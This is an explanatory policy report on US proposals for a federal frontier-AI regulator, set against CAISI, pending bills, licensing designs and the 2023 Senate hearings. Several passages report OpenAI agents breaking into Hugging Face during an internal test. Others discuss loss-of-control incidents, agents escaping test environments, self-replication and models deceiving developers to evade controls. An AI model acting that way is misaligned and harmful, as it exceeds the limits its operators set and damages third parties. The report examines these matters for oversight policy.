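# Proposals for a federal agency to regulate frontier AI in the United States

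## Who oversees frontier AI in the United States now

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company or other body that trains such models. Since May 2023, senators, AI companies and advocacy groups have proposed that the United States set up a federal body to oversee frontier AI. The proposals range from a new cabinet department that would issue permits for training advanced models to an office in the Commerce Department that would collect reports and license outside auditors. Congress had enacted none of them by early December 2026, and the federal office that tests frontier models does so only when the developer agrees.

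### What sets a frontier model apart

Developers train a frontier model on an enormous body of data and then test it to find out what it has learned, so a regulator can't compare its behavior with a specification, as with ordinary software. Because the tests come after training and may miss something, a legislator who wants to fix in advance which models a law covers needs a stand-in for capability. The usual one is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation (10^26 operations, for example) above which the law applies. Laws can also use dollar thresholds. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and add a $500 million revenue test for operators that offer them to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

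The same model, and often the same answer, can also serve both harmless and harmful purposes. Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, worked with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, on 600 chemistry questions with both good and bad applications, then put them to roughly 30 frontier models. Models that recognized a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. These are the company's own results, and answering such a question falls well short of helping someone build a weapon. But a rule against "dangerous chemistry answers" would be hard to write, because many of the same answers help legitimate chemists.

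Accidents are harder to investigate too. In May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. An AI system may give different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Isolating one computer may not contain an agent (a model that acts through software tools with little supervision) if the agent can reach other connected services. A system can also cause harm through its own unsafe decisions without being hacked, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, citing the workshop report.

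Most of the proposals focus on the same three catastrophic dangers. The first is that a model might give someone the expertise to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is cyberattack, in which a model finds and exploits weaknesses in computer systems faster than defenders can repair them. The third is loss of control, in which a model does things its operator did not allow.

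In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for developers. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) The document also provides something close to an official definition of loss of control. It says a control incident occurs when agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a normal cybersecurity incident targets a computer system, whereas a control incident originates in the AI system. An agent that makes an unauthorized payment on its own initiative might count, but one that follows an attacker's planted instructions does not. The subject had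 become pressing in July, when OpenAI agents undergoing an internal test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Not every proposal covers all of these dangers. The American AI Security Act, introduced in the House in November 2026, would direct reviewers to look for serious cyber threats and for help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, by contrast, includes loss of control over autonomous agents among the incidents that developers must report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). An agency may be unable to demand information about a danger that its statute leaves out.

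### How a federal agency gets its powers

A federal agency has the powers that Congress gives it by statute. A president can set up an office inside a department and tell existing agencies how to use their authority, but an executive order cannot by itself create a new legal duty for a private company. The order on AI security that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 illustrates this limit. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) describes binding cybersecurity directives for civilian agencies and a voluntary framework for frontier developers.

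Congress normally decides in the founding statute who runs the agency, which companies it covers, what it may demand of them and what penalties it may impose. Congress leaves most technical detail to the agency, which fills it in through notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes a draft rule, takes public comments, responds to the significant ones and issues a final rule with the force of law. Affected companies can sue, and a court can strike down a rule that exceeds the statute or that the agency has not adequately justified. Once a rule stands, the agency enforces it with the tools the statute provides, such as document demands, inspections, fines and orders to stop.

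The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require covered companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The rules would be due 90 days after enactment, which is fast given that the comment period alone commonly takes 30 to 60 days. Companies would report covered incidents within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. According to Broadband Breakfast, the maximum penalties would be $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

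Congress usually funds an agency in two steps. An authorization permits spending up to some level, and an appropriation, typically annual, supplies the money. CAISI's present allocation is $10 million. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft of June 2026, would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI in fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Even if the draft became law, appropriators could supply less.

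### The range of powers

Voluntary testing is the weakest arrangement on offer. A developer lets government scientists examine a model, and may decline or withdraw.

Registration requires developers to tell the government that they exist and what they are training, but gives it no authority over the work. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 created a similar requirement, using the Defense Production Act of 1950 to demand reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

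Incident reporting requires developers to notify the government when something goes wrong. It gives officials evidence from real failures, but only after they happen and only if the developer notices and classifies them correctly. In an audit, an outsider checks the developer's practices against a standard. The auditor may be a public official or, as in the bipartisan FRONTIER Act of July 2026, a private assessor that the government licenses.

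Under licensing, a developer needs a permit to carry out a covered activity, such as a large training run, and the agency can refuse or withdraw it. Under premarket approval, the agency must clear each model before release. Medicine has both, since state boards license doctors and the Food and Drug Administration approves new drugs. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the strictest licensing proposal. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* describes a Department of Artificial Intelligence with authority over permits and the definition of advanced AI.

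Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying it. MeriTalk reports that the developer could deploy the model anyway if the government missed its deadline. The approval rule would therefore be less strict if the NSA had too few staff to finish reviews on time.

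An emergency stop lets officials suspend a model's development or use when they judge the danger imminent. It is the most drastic power in a single case, but officials might never use it against most developers, whereas a licensing system applies to every covered company all the time. It also depends on the weaker powers, because officials cannot stop what they have not heard about. A bill's definitions can also leave gaps. The AI Kill Switch Act defines a covered incident as one outside structured testing and covers systems offered to third parties, so it might not apply to a breach like the one at Hugging Face, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

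### The position in December 2026

No federal body can routinely block the release of a frontier model. The closest to a federal overseer is CAISI, an office within NIST that the Biden administration founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and changed its emphasis. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department's complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." The office has since officially become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the bills that would write it into law call it CAISI. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*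 notes that the order changed terminology but not the scope of existing law.

CAISI is a testing and liaison office, not a regulator. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center is industry's primary point of contact in government for testing. It develops guidelines, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks," such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems for hidden malicious behavior and is supposed to guard American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments.

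OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. In 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before and after deployment, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The center therefore has access to models from the leading American companies, but it has no statutory power to compel that access or to block a release if the results are bad.

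Congress has never formally authorized the center. The House Science Committee advanced a bill to do so in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but it had not become law by December. Without a statute, the executive branch can change the center's purpose or supervision without a vote in Congress. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites two unnamed former officials who said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The same report describes the center as having stopped publishing its research, although the center co-wrote the October incident practices. The gap that prompted questions from Congress in August concerned its reports on how safely particular systems perform.

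Several White House initiatives in 2026 changed the federal arrangements around CAISI but added no compulsory powers over developers. The June order invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them more widely, and it rules out mandatory licensing. On September 29, six technology companies signed a one-page accord on internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) classes the accord as voluntary. Trump called its standards "morally binding," according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The force, which he announced on October 4, coordinates federal policy under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

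Other agencies apply general laws to AI. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a developer that deceives customers about safety. The Justice Department prosecutes people who use AI to break into computers, and the Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips. Medical device and car regulators oversee AI in those products. None of these laws requires a general safety review of a frontier model before release.

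Some states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties. Neither law requires developers to get a state license before releasing a model, and Congress could preempt both, meaning override them with federal law.

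Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Main proposals, May 2023 to November 2026

- May 16, 2023: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, proposes a federal licensing agency in testimony to a Senate subcommittee.
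- September 8, 2023: Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley publish a framework for an independent licensing body.
- November 15, 2023: Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduce the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act.
- April 2024: The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, publishes a model bill for a stand-alone regulator.
- April 16, 2024: Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King publish a framework for federal oversight of extreme AI risks.
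- December 19, 2024: Romney and colleagues introduce the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, with a review office in the Commerce Department.
- September 29, 2025: Hawley and Blumenthal introduce the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, with mandatory testing under the Energy Department.
- June 4, 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan release the Great American AI Act draft.
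- July 23, 2026: Obernolte, Trahan and colleagues introduce the FRONTIER Act.
- July 23, 2026: Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act.
- July 2026: Senator Mark Warner proposes the SAFE AI Act, with model testing led by NIST.
- September 2026: Sanders and Casar introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.
- November 10, 2026: Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduce the American AI Security Act.
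- November 19, 2026: Trahan releases an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act.

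## Deciding between a new agency and stronger existing ones

Several departments already have some power over AI, so anyone who proposes a new agency has to show what those departments cannot do. In September 2026, President Trump said that existing authorities provide adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The dispute is about whether the law lacks a needed power and, separately, who should hold that power if it does.

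### The case for existing regulators

Many harms from AI arise when someone uses it for a particular purpose, as when a biased hiring tool harms job applicants or a faulty diagnostic program harms patients. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) already has expertise in hiring, as does the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in medical devices. Both have investigators, precedents and rules that apply whether or not a company used AI.

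IBM argued for this approach in May 2023, at the same Senate hearing where Sam Altman asked for a licensing agency. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, recommended "precision regulation," the company's term for rules on particular uses of AI that get stricter as the risk rises. When asked about a new agency, she said Congress should build on existing regulators and avoid slowing the response to present risks. IBM had a commercial interest in this position, since rules on uses place much of the burden on the businesses that deploy AI.

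Three weeks earlier, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the EEOC and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had issued a joint statement saying that existing law applies to automated systems just as it applies to other practices. The statement dealt with discrimination and bias, so it is good evidence that civil rights law covers a lending algorithm, but it doesn't establish that any agency can inspect a training run. Enforcement can also change while the statutes stay the same. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, the legal theory that fits many biased algorithms best.

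The House's bipartisan AI task force reached a similar conclusion in December 2024. Its report endorsed a sectoral structure, in which each regulator handles AI within its own field, and advised Congress to proceed step by step. By July 2026, the task force's chair, Jay Obernolte, had introduced the FRONTIER Act, and its co-chair, Ted Lieu, had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Both bills would give new powers to existing departments, which fits the report's preference for existing institutions, but their sponsors evidently thought that sectoral law had gaps.

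Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued since 2023 against a general AI regulator. He wants policymakers to judge AI by its results in use rather than restrict computing in advance. Regulators can already recall dangerous products, courts can award damages, and the FTC can pursue unfair practices. A new agency would add a second review for products that other agencies already check, and companies would wait while it hired staff and wrote rules.

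The risk of duplication depends on how many companies the agency would cover. A regulator for every AI product would overlap with the FDA, the EEOC and many other agencies, much more than a regulator for a handful of frontier developers would. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, for example, would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The objection about delay applies to a new agency of any size.

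### Risks that arise before a product exists

A sector regulator's authority depends on a product or a regulated activity. The FDA can act when a company markets a medical device, but a model in training is not yet part of a device, a car or a lending decision. A developer may also use the model internally for months before any customer sees it. During that time, no sector regulator is responsible for preventing its theft or for keeping agents built on it from escaping a test environment.

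In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations wrote to Senate leaders about this gap (ARI 2026). They asked that models be examined before internal as well as external deployment and that the government set binding safety standards. They also complained that companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

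One general-purpose model may underlie thousands of products, and if it has a dangerous flaw, each existing regulator can act only on the products in its own field. The FDA can stop the sale of a medical device that uses the model, but it has no general power to make the model's developer retrain or contain it. Each agency would also need its own specialists to find the flaw.

Expertise is a good argument for relying on existing agencies. The Energy Department's laboratories already understand nuclear weapons and the NSA understands cyberattacks, so a new agency would have to borrow their people or compete for them. Thierer's reliance on recalls and lawsuits is harder to defend for catastrophic risks, because a court can't reverse a mass-casualty attack and a company may be unable to pay for the damage. That is a reason to give a regulator power to act before the harm occurs, but the regulator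 could be an existing department.

### The Hugging Face attack as a test case

From July 11 to July 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. The incident is relevant to the choice between a new agency and stronger existing ones because no sector regulator had obvious jurisdiction over it.

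No federal statute clearly required OpenAI to tell an agency about the attack. The Securities and Exchange Commission makes public companies disclose material cyber incidents, but both companies were private. A 2022 law on cyber incident reporting focuses on critical infrastructure and places the duty to report mainly on the victim. CAISI could receive a report only if OpenAI chose to make one.

California's SB 53 comes closer, but most of its categories of "critical safety incident" require an injury, a death or a realized catastrophe. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue over whether the attack qualifies. Even a strict federal reporting duty would not have led OpenAI to report before July 20, because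 the company had not yet identified its own agents as the source.

Existing powers are much stronger for investigating an incident. The FBI can investigate a computer intrusion under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and prosecutors can seek documents through a grand jury. The FTC can demand documents and testimony if it suspects an unfair or deceptive practice. But their investigators look for violations of law, and no one at either agency has the routine job of explaining why a model's safeguards failed. Two private research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published investigations in August, but neither can compel a developer to cooperate.

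No agency had clear authority to order OpenAI to stop the test. The Commerce Department can use export controls, and the Kill Switch Act's sponsors said it had used them to restrict access to two Anthropic models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. Export controls can apply to foreign customers and even to foreign employees inside the United States, but they don't govern whether an American company may run a model on its own servers. The FTC could have asked a court for an injunction, but it would have needed time and a novel theory of consumer harm.

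The FRONTIER Act would fill part of this gap. Crowell & Moring note that emergency orders under the act could restrict a developer's internal use of a model as well as its deployment, if the commerce secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft bill would let only the Commerce Department seek a halt, and only from a federal judge in Washington. The law firm Baker Botts gives the bill's threshold as a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The July attack caused no harm on that scale, so officials would have had to show that much worse harm was likely to follow soon.

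**Imposing a penalty.** The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally punishes intentional unauthorized access. Prosecutors cannot charge an AI agent, and they would struggle to prove that OpenAI's staff intended the break-in. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice unless the practice violated a specific rule or order. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, but the result would be uncertain. Two pending bills, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make developers and operators of agents liable for hacking incidents.

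Trump's claim about existing authority is therefore fairly strong for investigation but weak for early notice and a rapid halt. The case does not by itself justify a new agency, however. Congress could give the missing powers to the Commerce Department, and a new agency without authority over internal testing would have been as powerless as CAISI.

### Writing CAISI into law

Many lawmakers prefer to strengthen existing offices. The most cautious proposal is the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363. The June 22 substitute text would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST, with $20 million a year. The center could make voluntary testing agreements with developers and carry out classified and unclassified evaluations. Its director could send findings directly to the National Security Council. The text expressly denies the director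 any regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority.

It would also bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from regulating a developer's related activities using information the developer gave the center. If OpenAI had reported the July attack under such an agreement, a regulator would have had to get the facts some other way before acting on them. The restriction has a sensible purpose, since companies will probably share more if the information can't be used against them. But it would make the center a poor source of evidence for any future regulator.

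The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would write CAISI into law and impose duties on developers. Developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and undergo audits by independent verification organizations that the Commerce Department would oversee, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). CAISI would analyze the audit reports. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) treats a company with more than $50 million in annual revenue as a frontier developer once it starts training a frontier model, before any release. It also counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt.

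These definitions would fit the July attack much better than H.R. 9363 would. They also show that Congress can regulate the training stage without creating a new agency. Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and its sponsors later split it up.

### Warner's bills and the Senate talks

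Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 legislative package would give NIST several jobs. NIST would lead model testing under the SAFE AI Act, which mainly addresses AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. It would also write technical standards for consumer AI agents under another bill (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026).

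The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) is the bill in the package that deals with frontier risks. Warner's office describes a mandatory secure testing environment for the most advanced models, but the bill's duties are narrower than that suggests. An AI Risk Board within NIST would identify which capabilities pose a serious risk. At least 21 days before putting a model with any of those capabilities on the market, the provider would give the NSA's AI Security Center access to it, including its weights (the numbers the model learned in training). The provider would also enter the model in a NIST registry.

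If a provider failed to give the NSA access, NIST would notify the attorney general, who would enforce the bill. The provider would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand over access before facing fines of at least $100,000 a day. The NSA could recommend changes, but following them would be voluntary, and the bill provides no power to refuse release.

This arrangement uses existing expertise but divides one task among three bodies. It also begins only at commercial release, so it would not have required OpenAI to show anyone the agents it was testing in July. A separate incident-reporting system, which Warner's office compares to aviation's, would also be voluntary.

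In September, Senate negotiators discussed giving the Commerce Department a stronger role. Reuters reported that they were considering letting the secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test products. With these powers, an existing department could have come close to being a frontier AI regulator. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

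### The FTC route

Another group of senators chose the FTC. On September 24, 2026, Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford presented a bill that would have the commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. Companies would disclose the data their models collect, their safeguards for users and their measures against misuse or dangerous operation, according to WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*. The bill, the AI Systems Transparency Act, would cover both open-source and closed models. Companies would update their disclosures when they release a new model or substantially change an old one.

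An earlier House bill, H.R. 8094, would have the FTC write transparency rules with help from NIST, the Commerce Department and the White House science office. It would exempt fully open-source models, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the bill relies on the FTC's existing enforcement powers and creates no new penalties.

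The FTC could start sooner than a new agency because it already has investigators and litigators. It has experience checking whether companies' public claims are true, but judging whether a model is safe is a different skill. A developer that accurately described weak safeguards might satisfy a disclosure law. Neil Chilson, the FTC's former chief technologist, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* that companies might be wary of the commission's rulemaking at a time when critics call it politicized.

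The FTC has already begun to use its general powers. On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. A federal agency can therefore examine the industry without new legislation. It is much less certain that the FTC can turn its findings into safety requirements, because it would still have to prove deception or unfair harm to consumers.

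### What it takes to start an agency

The CFPB is a fairly encouraging precedent for a new agency. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 21, 2010, and it took over consumer finance powers from seven existing agencies exactly a year later. It spent roughly $120 million in fiscal 2011 and $300 million in fiscal 2012. By then it had nearly 1,000 employees, many of whom had come from the older regulators.

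Even so, the bureau opened without its full powers. Senate Republicans refused to confirm a director, and without one the bureau could not use its new authority over payday lenders and many other companies outside banking. President Obama installed Richard Cordray by recess appointment in January 2012. The bureau issued its central mortgage rule a year later, and the rule took effect in January 2014, three and a half years after the statute passed.

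The Department of Homeland Security opened faster and was far larger. President Bush signed its founding law on November 25, 2002. The department formally began in January 2003 and absorbed most of its 22 component agencies, with about 170,000 employees, on March 1. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that creating the department Bush proposed would cost about $3 billion over five years. The Government Accountability Office put the merger on its list of high-risk federal programs in 2003, and parts of the department's management were still there two decades later.

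A frontier AI agency would be much smaller than either, so the DHS figures are a poor guide to its likely cost. The DHS merger better illustrates the risk of moving offices that already work. Critics blamed the Federal Emergency Management Agency's loss of standing inside the department for part of the failed response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Moving CAISI's testers or the NSA's AI specialists into a new agency could likewise interrupt the government's current testing.

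The CFPB's timetable is more relevant, though probably optimistic for an AI agency, because the bureau inherited examiners and existing rules, while an AI agency would inherit a small testing center and almost no binding rules. Congress can set short deadlines (H.R. 9363 allows 60 days to establish its center, and Warner's bill allows 90 for its board), but a board can be legally established well before it can evaluate a model.

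### When each choice is better

Existing agencies are the better choice for harms in fields that a regulator already knows, such as medicine or lending. They are also better when regulators lack only a narrow power. For example, Congress can give the Commerce Department the power to require incident reports within days, or to stop a dangerous internal test, sooner than it can build a new agency. The department would still need enough specialists to recognize an emergency, and its leaders would have to be willing to act against companies they may also be trying to promote.

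A new agency becomes more attractive if Congress wants officials to continuously inspect how companies train models and use them internally. No department does that work now, and it would be hard to do as a secondary duty. The case for a new agency is also stronger if the department that would otherwise do it has other duties that conflict with safety. CAISI, for example, tests American models while also guarding American technology against burdensome foreign rules. A new agency's main regulations would probably not take effect for several years, so its supporters need a plan for emergencies in the meantime.

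Congress could combine the two approaches by giving Commerce temporary powers and setting a date for their transfer, much as it did with the CFPB. H.R. 9363 would take a limited step in this direction by allowing, but not requiring, the commerce secretary to study whether the center should become a separate agency within the department. However, the center's legal authority would expire after five years.

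## Licensing developers, from the 2023 testimony to the Senate frameworks

Under Anthropic's draft bill, a developer may train and release models unless the Commerce Department persuades a judge to stop it. Licensing would instead require the developer to get the government's approval before it begins. People who called for an AI agency in 2023 usually wanted it to have this power, and developers, scientists and senators of both parties asked for some version of it. The senators have since written more precise proposals. OpenAI, the first developer to ask Congress for licenses, later opposed requiring government approval before release.

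### How a license would work

A licensing law must first establish who has to apply and when. Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations, above the law's threshold of 10^26. If the law licenses development, the company must apply before it starts the run. If the law licenses only deployment, the company can train the model without a license but must apply before releasing it widely. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that a government could license either the company or the activity. Licensing companies would give officials fewer applications to read but less information about each model.

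The company would then have to show that it can do the work safely. For a development license, Anderljung and colleagues suggest security strong enough to prevent theft of the model, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. For a deployment license, the company would show that it had tested the finished model for dangerous capabilities and checked how reliably the model does what people intend. It would also have to give outside experts enough access and time to examine the model properly.

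The agency could refuse the license, issue it, or issue it with conditions. Anderljung and colleagues would match a model's restrictions to its assessed risk. A model that is extremely unlikely to cause severe harm would need no extra restrictions. If the tests were inconclusive, the developer might have to keep the model's weights away from risky recipients and watch for new dangers for a period such as 12 months. If a model had some dangerous uses, the developer might be allowed to offer it only to customers whose identity it had checked. If the developer could not reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it could not release the model.

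After issuing a license, the agency has to check whether the holder still meets the conditions, typically through reports, inspections and audits. Anderljung and colleagues suggest repeating a light version of the risk assessment every three months or so, because users keep finding ways to get better results from a model after its release. Connecting a model to new software tools can also make it more capable without further training.

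A federal license often runs for a fixed term. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies work, a license usually stays in force until the agency decides on renewal, provided the holder applied on time. Before withdrawing a license, the agency must normally give the holder written notice and a chance to comply. It can skip that step if the violation was willful or if public safety requires immediate action, as it might if criminals were using a model to attack hospitals.

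The advocacy group ControlAI proposes a stricter version, in which a regulator would issue three tiers of license to control the risks from a model before, during and after development. The regulator would also ban certain capabilities, including unauthorized self-replication and escape from a test environment.

### Why fines might come too late

A regulator that relies on fines acts after a violation. Anderljung and colleagues think that may be too late for a frontier model, partly because it may have dangerous capabilities that even its developer has not noticed. People may also find ways around its safeguards, or copy or steal the model. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it shared only with researchers who applied. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, and a fine could not have reversed the leak.

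The paper had 24 authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author necessarily agreed with every claim. They doubted that a deployment license would be enough, because a model could be stolen or used internally before release. Such a license would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Federal law already controls research in a few dangerous fields. Builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate and must fly under restrictions. Most people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules and accept inspections. These are useful but imperfect precedents for licensing AI development, because an AI examiner may have to look for a capability that no earlier model had, rather than work from a list of known germs as a laboratory inspector does.

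Anderljung and colleagues considered licensing appropriate only for the highest-risk work, and only if other approaches seemed inadequate. They did not recommend adopting it immediately, and warned that applying it to the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They also wanted governments to invest in standards, tests and expert staff, because officials who acted too early might lock in bad rules. The paper takes no position on whether a new or an existing agency should do the work, so it offers more support for licensing than for a new agency.

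Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) argued in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future models and to halt it if worrying capabilities appeared. The evidence of danger is much stronger now, particularly for cyberattacks and loss of control, but preparations have lagged behind. The federal practices for frontier training published in October 2026 are still voluntary.

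### The hearing of May 16, 2023

Altman's prepared remarks to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on technology were fairly cautious. He said the government might consider licensing and testing requirements for models above some level of capability. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he offered registration as an alternative to licensing.

Altman became more specific when Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three reforms. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush record of the hearing, Altman wanted a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. He also wanted independent audits and tests that a model must pass before deployment, including one to check whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers.

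Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed Altman on whom the law would cover. Altman said a compute threshold would be the easiest definition, though it would have to change as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as helping to create novel biological agents or manipulating people's beliefs. Models below the threshold would face lighter rules, so that the law did not hold back startups, researchers and open-source projects.

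Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry, went further and asked for a cabinet-level organization. He argued that AI posed so many risks and changed so fast that an agency had to oversee it full time. He wanted products to be reviewed for safety before wide release, as the FDA does with drugs, and wanted a power to recall them afterward. Marcus was worried about products that companies were already releasing to 100 million people without outside review, whereas Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for much more powerful systems still to come.

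Several senators liked the idea. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a license, and said Congress should empower an agency that could put a developer out of business. When he questioned IBM's Christina Montgomery, who opposed a new agency, she conceded that some AI tools might need a license. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had concluded that Congress could never keep up with technology and that an agency was essential. Dick Durbin of Illinois said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

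Other senators had doubts. Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme for something so vast, and she pointed out that Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without one. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that companies would "run circles around" ten new agencies if Congress did not give the agencies money and scientific expertise. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate, and he proposed letting injured people sue instead. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps.

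### Microsoft and the scientists

Nine days later, Microsoft published *Governing AI*, a policy blueprint that called for a new agency to license highly capable models and the data centers that run them. Developers would notify the government before large training runs and test their models before release, while data-center operators would have to know who their customers were. Licensing data centers has a practical advantage because they are large and hard to hide. Microsoft also owned many of them, which is one reason critics said licensing would serve established companies.

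On July 25, 2023, the same subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He wanted new models to pass safety tests, some run by government security experts, before the public could use them. He did not tie this form of premarket approval to a license for the developer or to a new agency.

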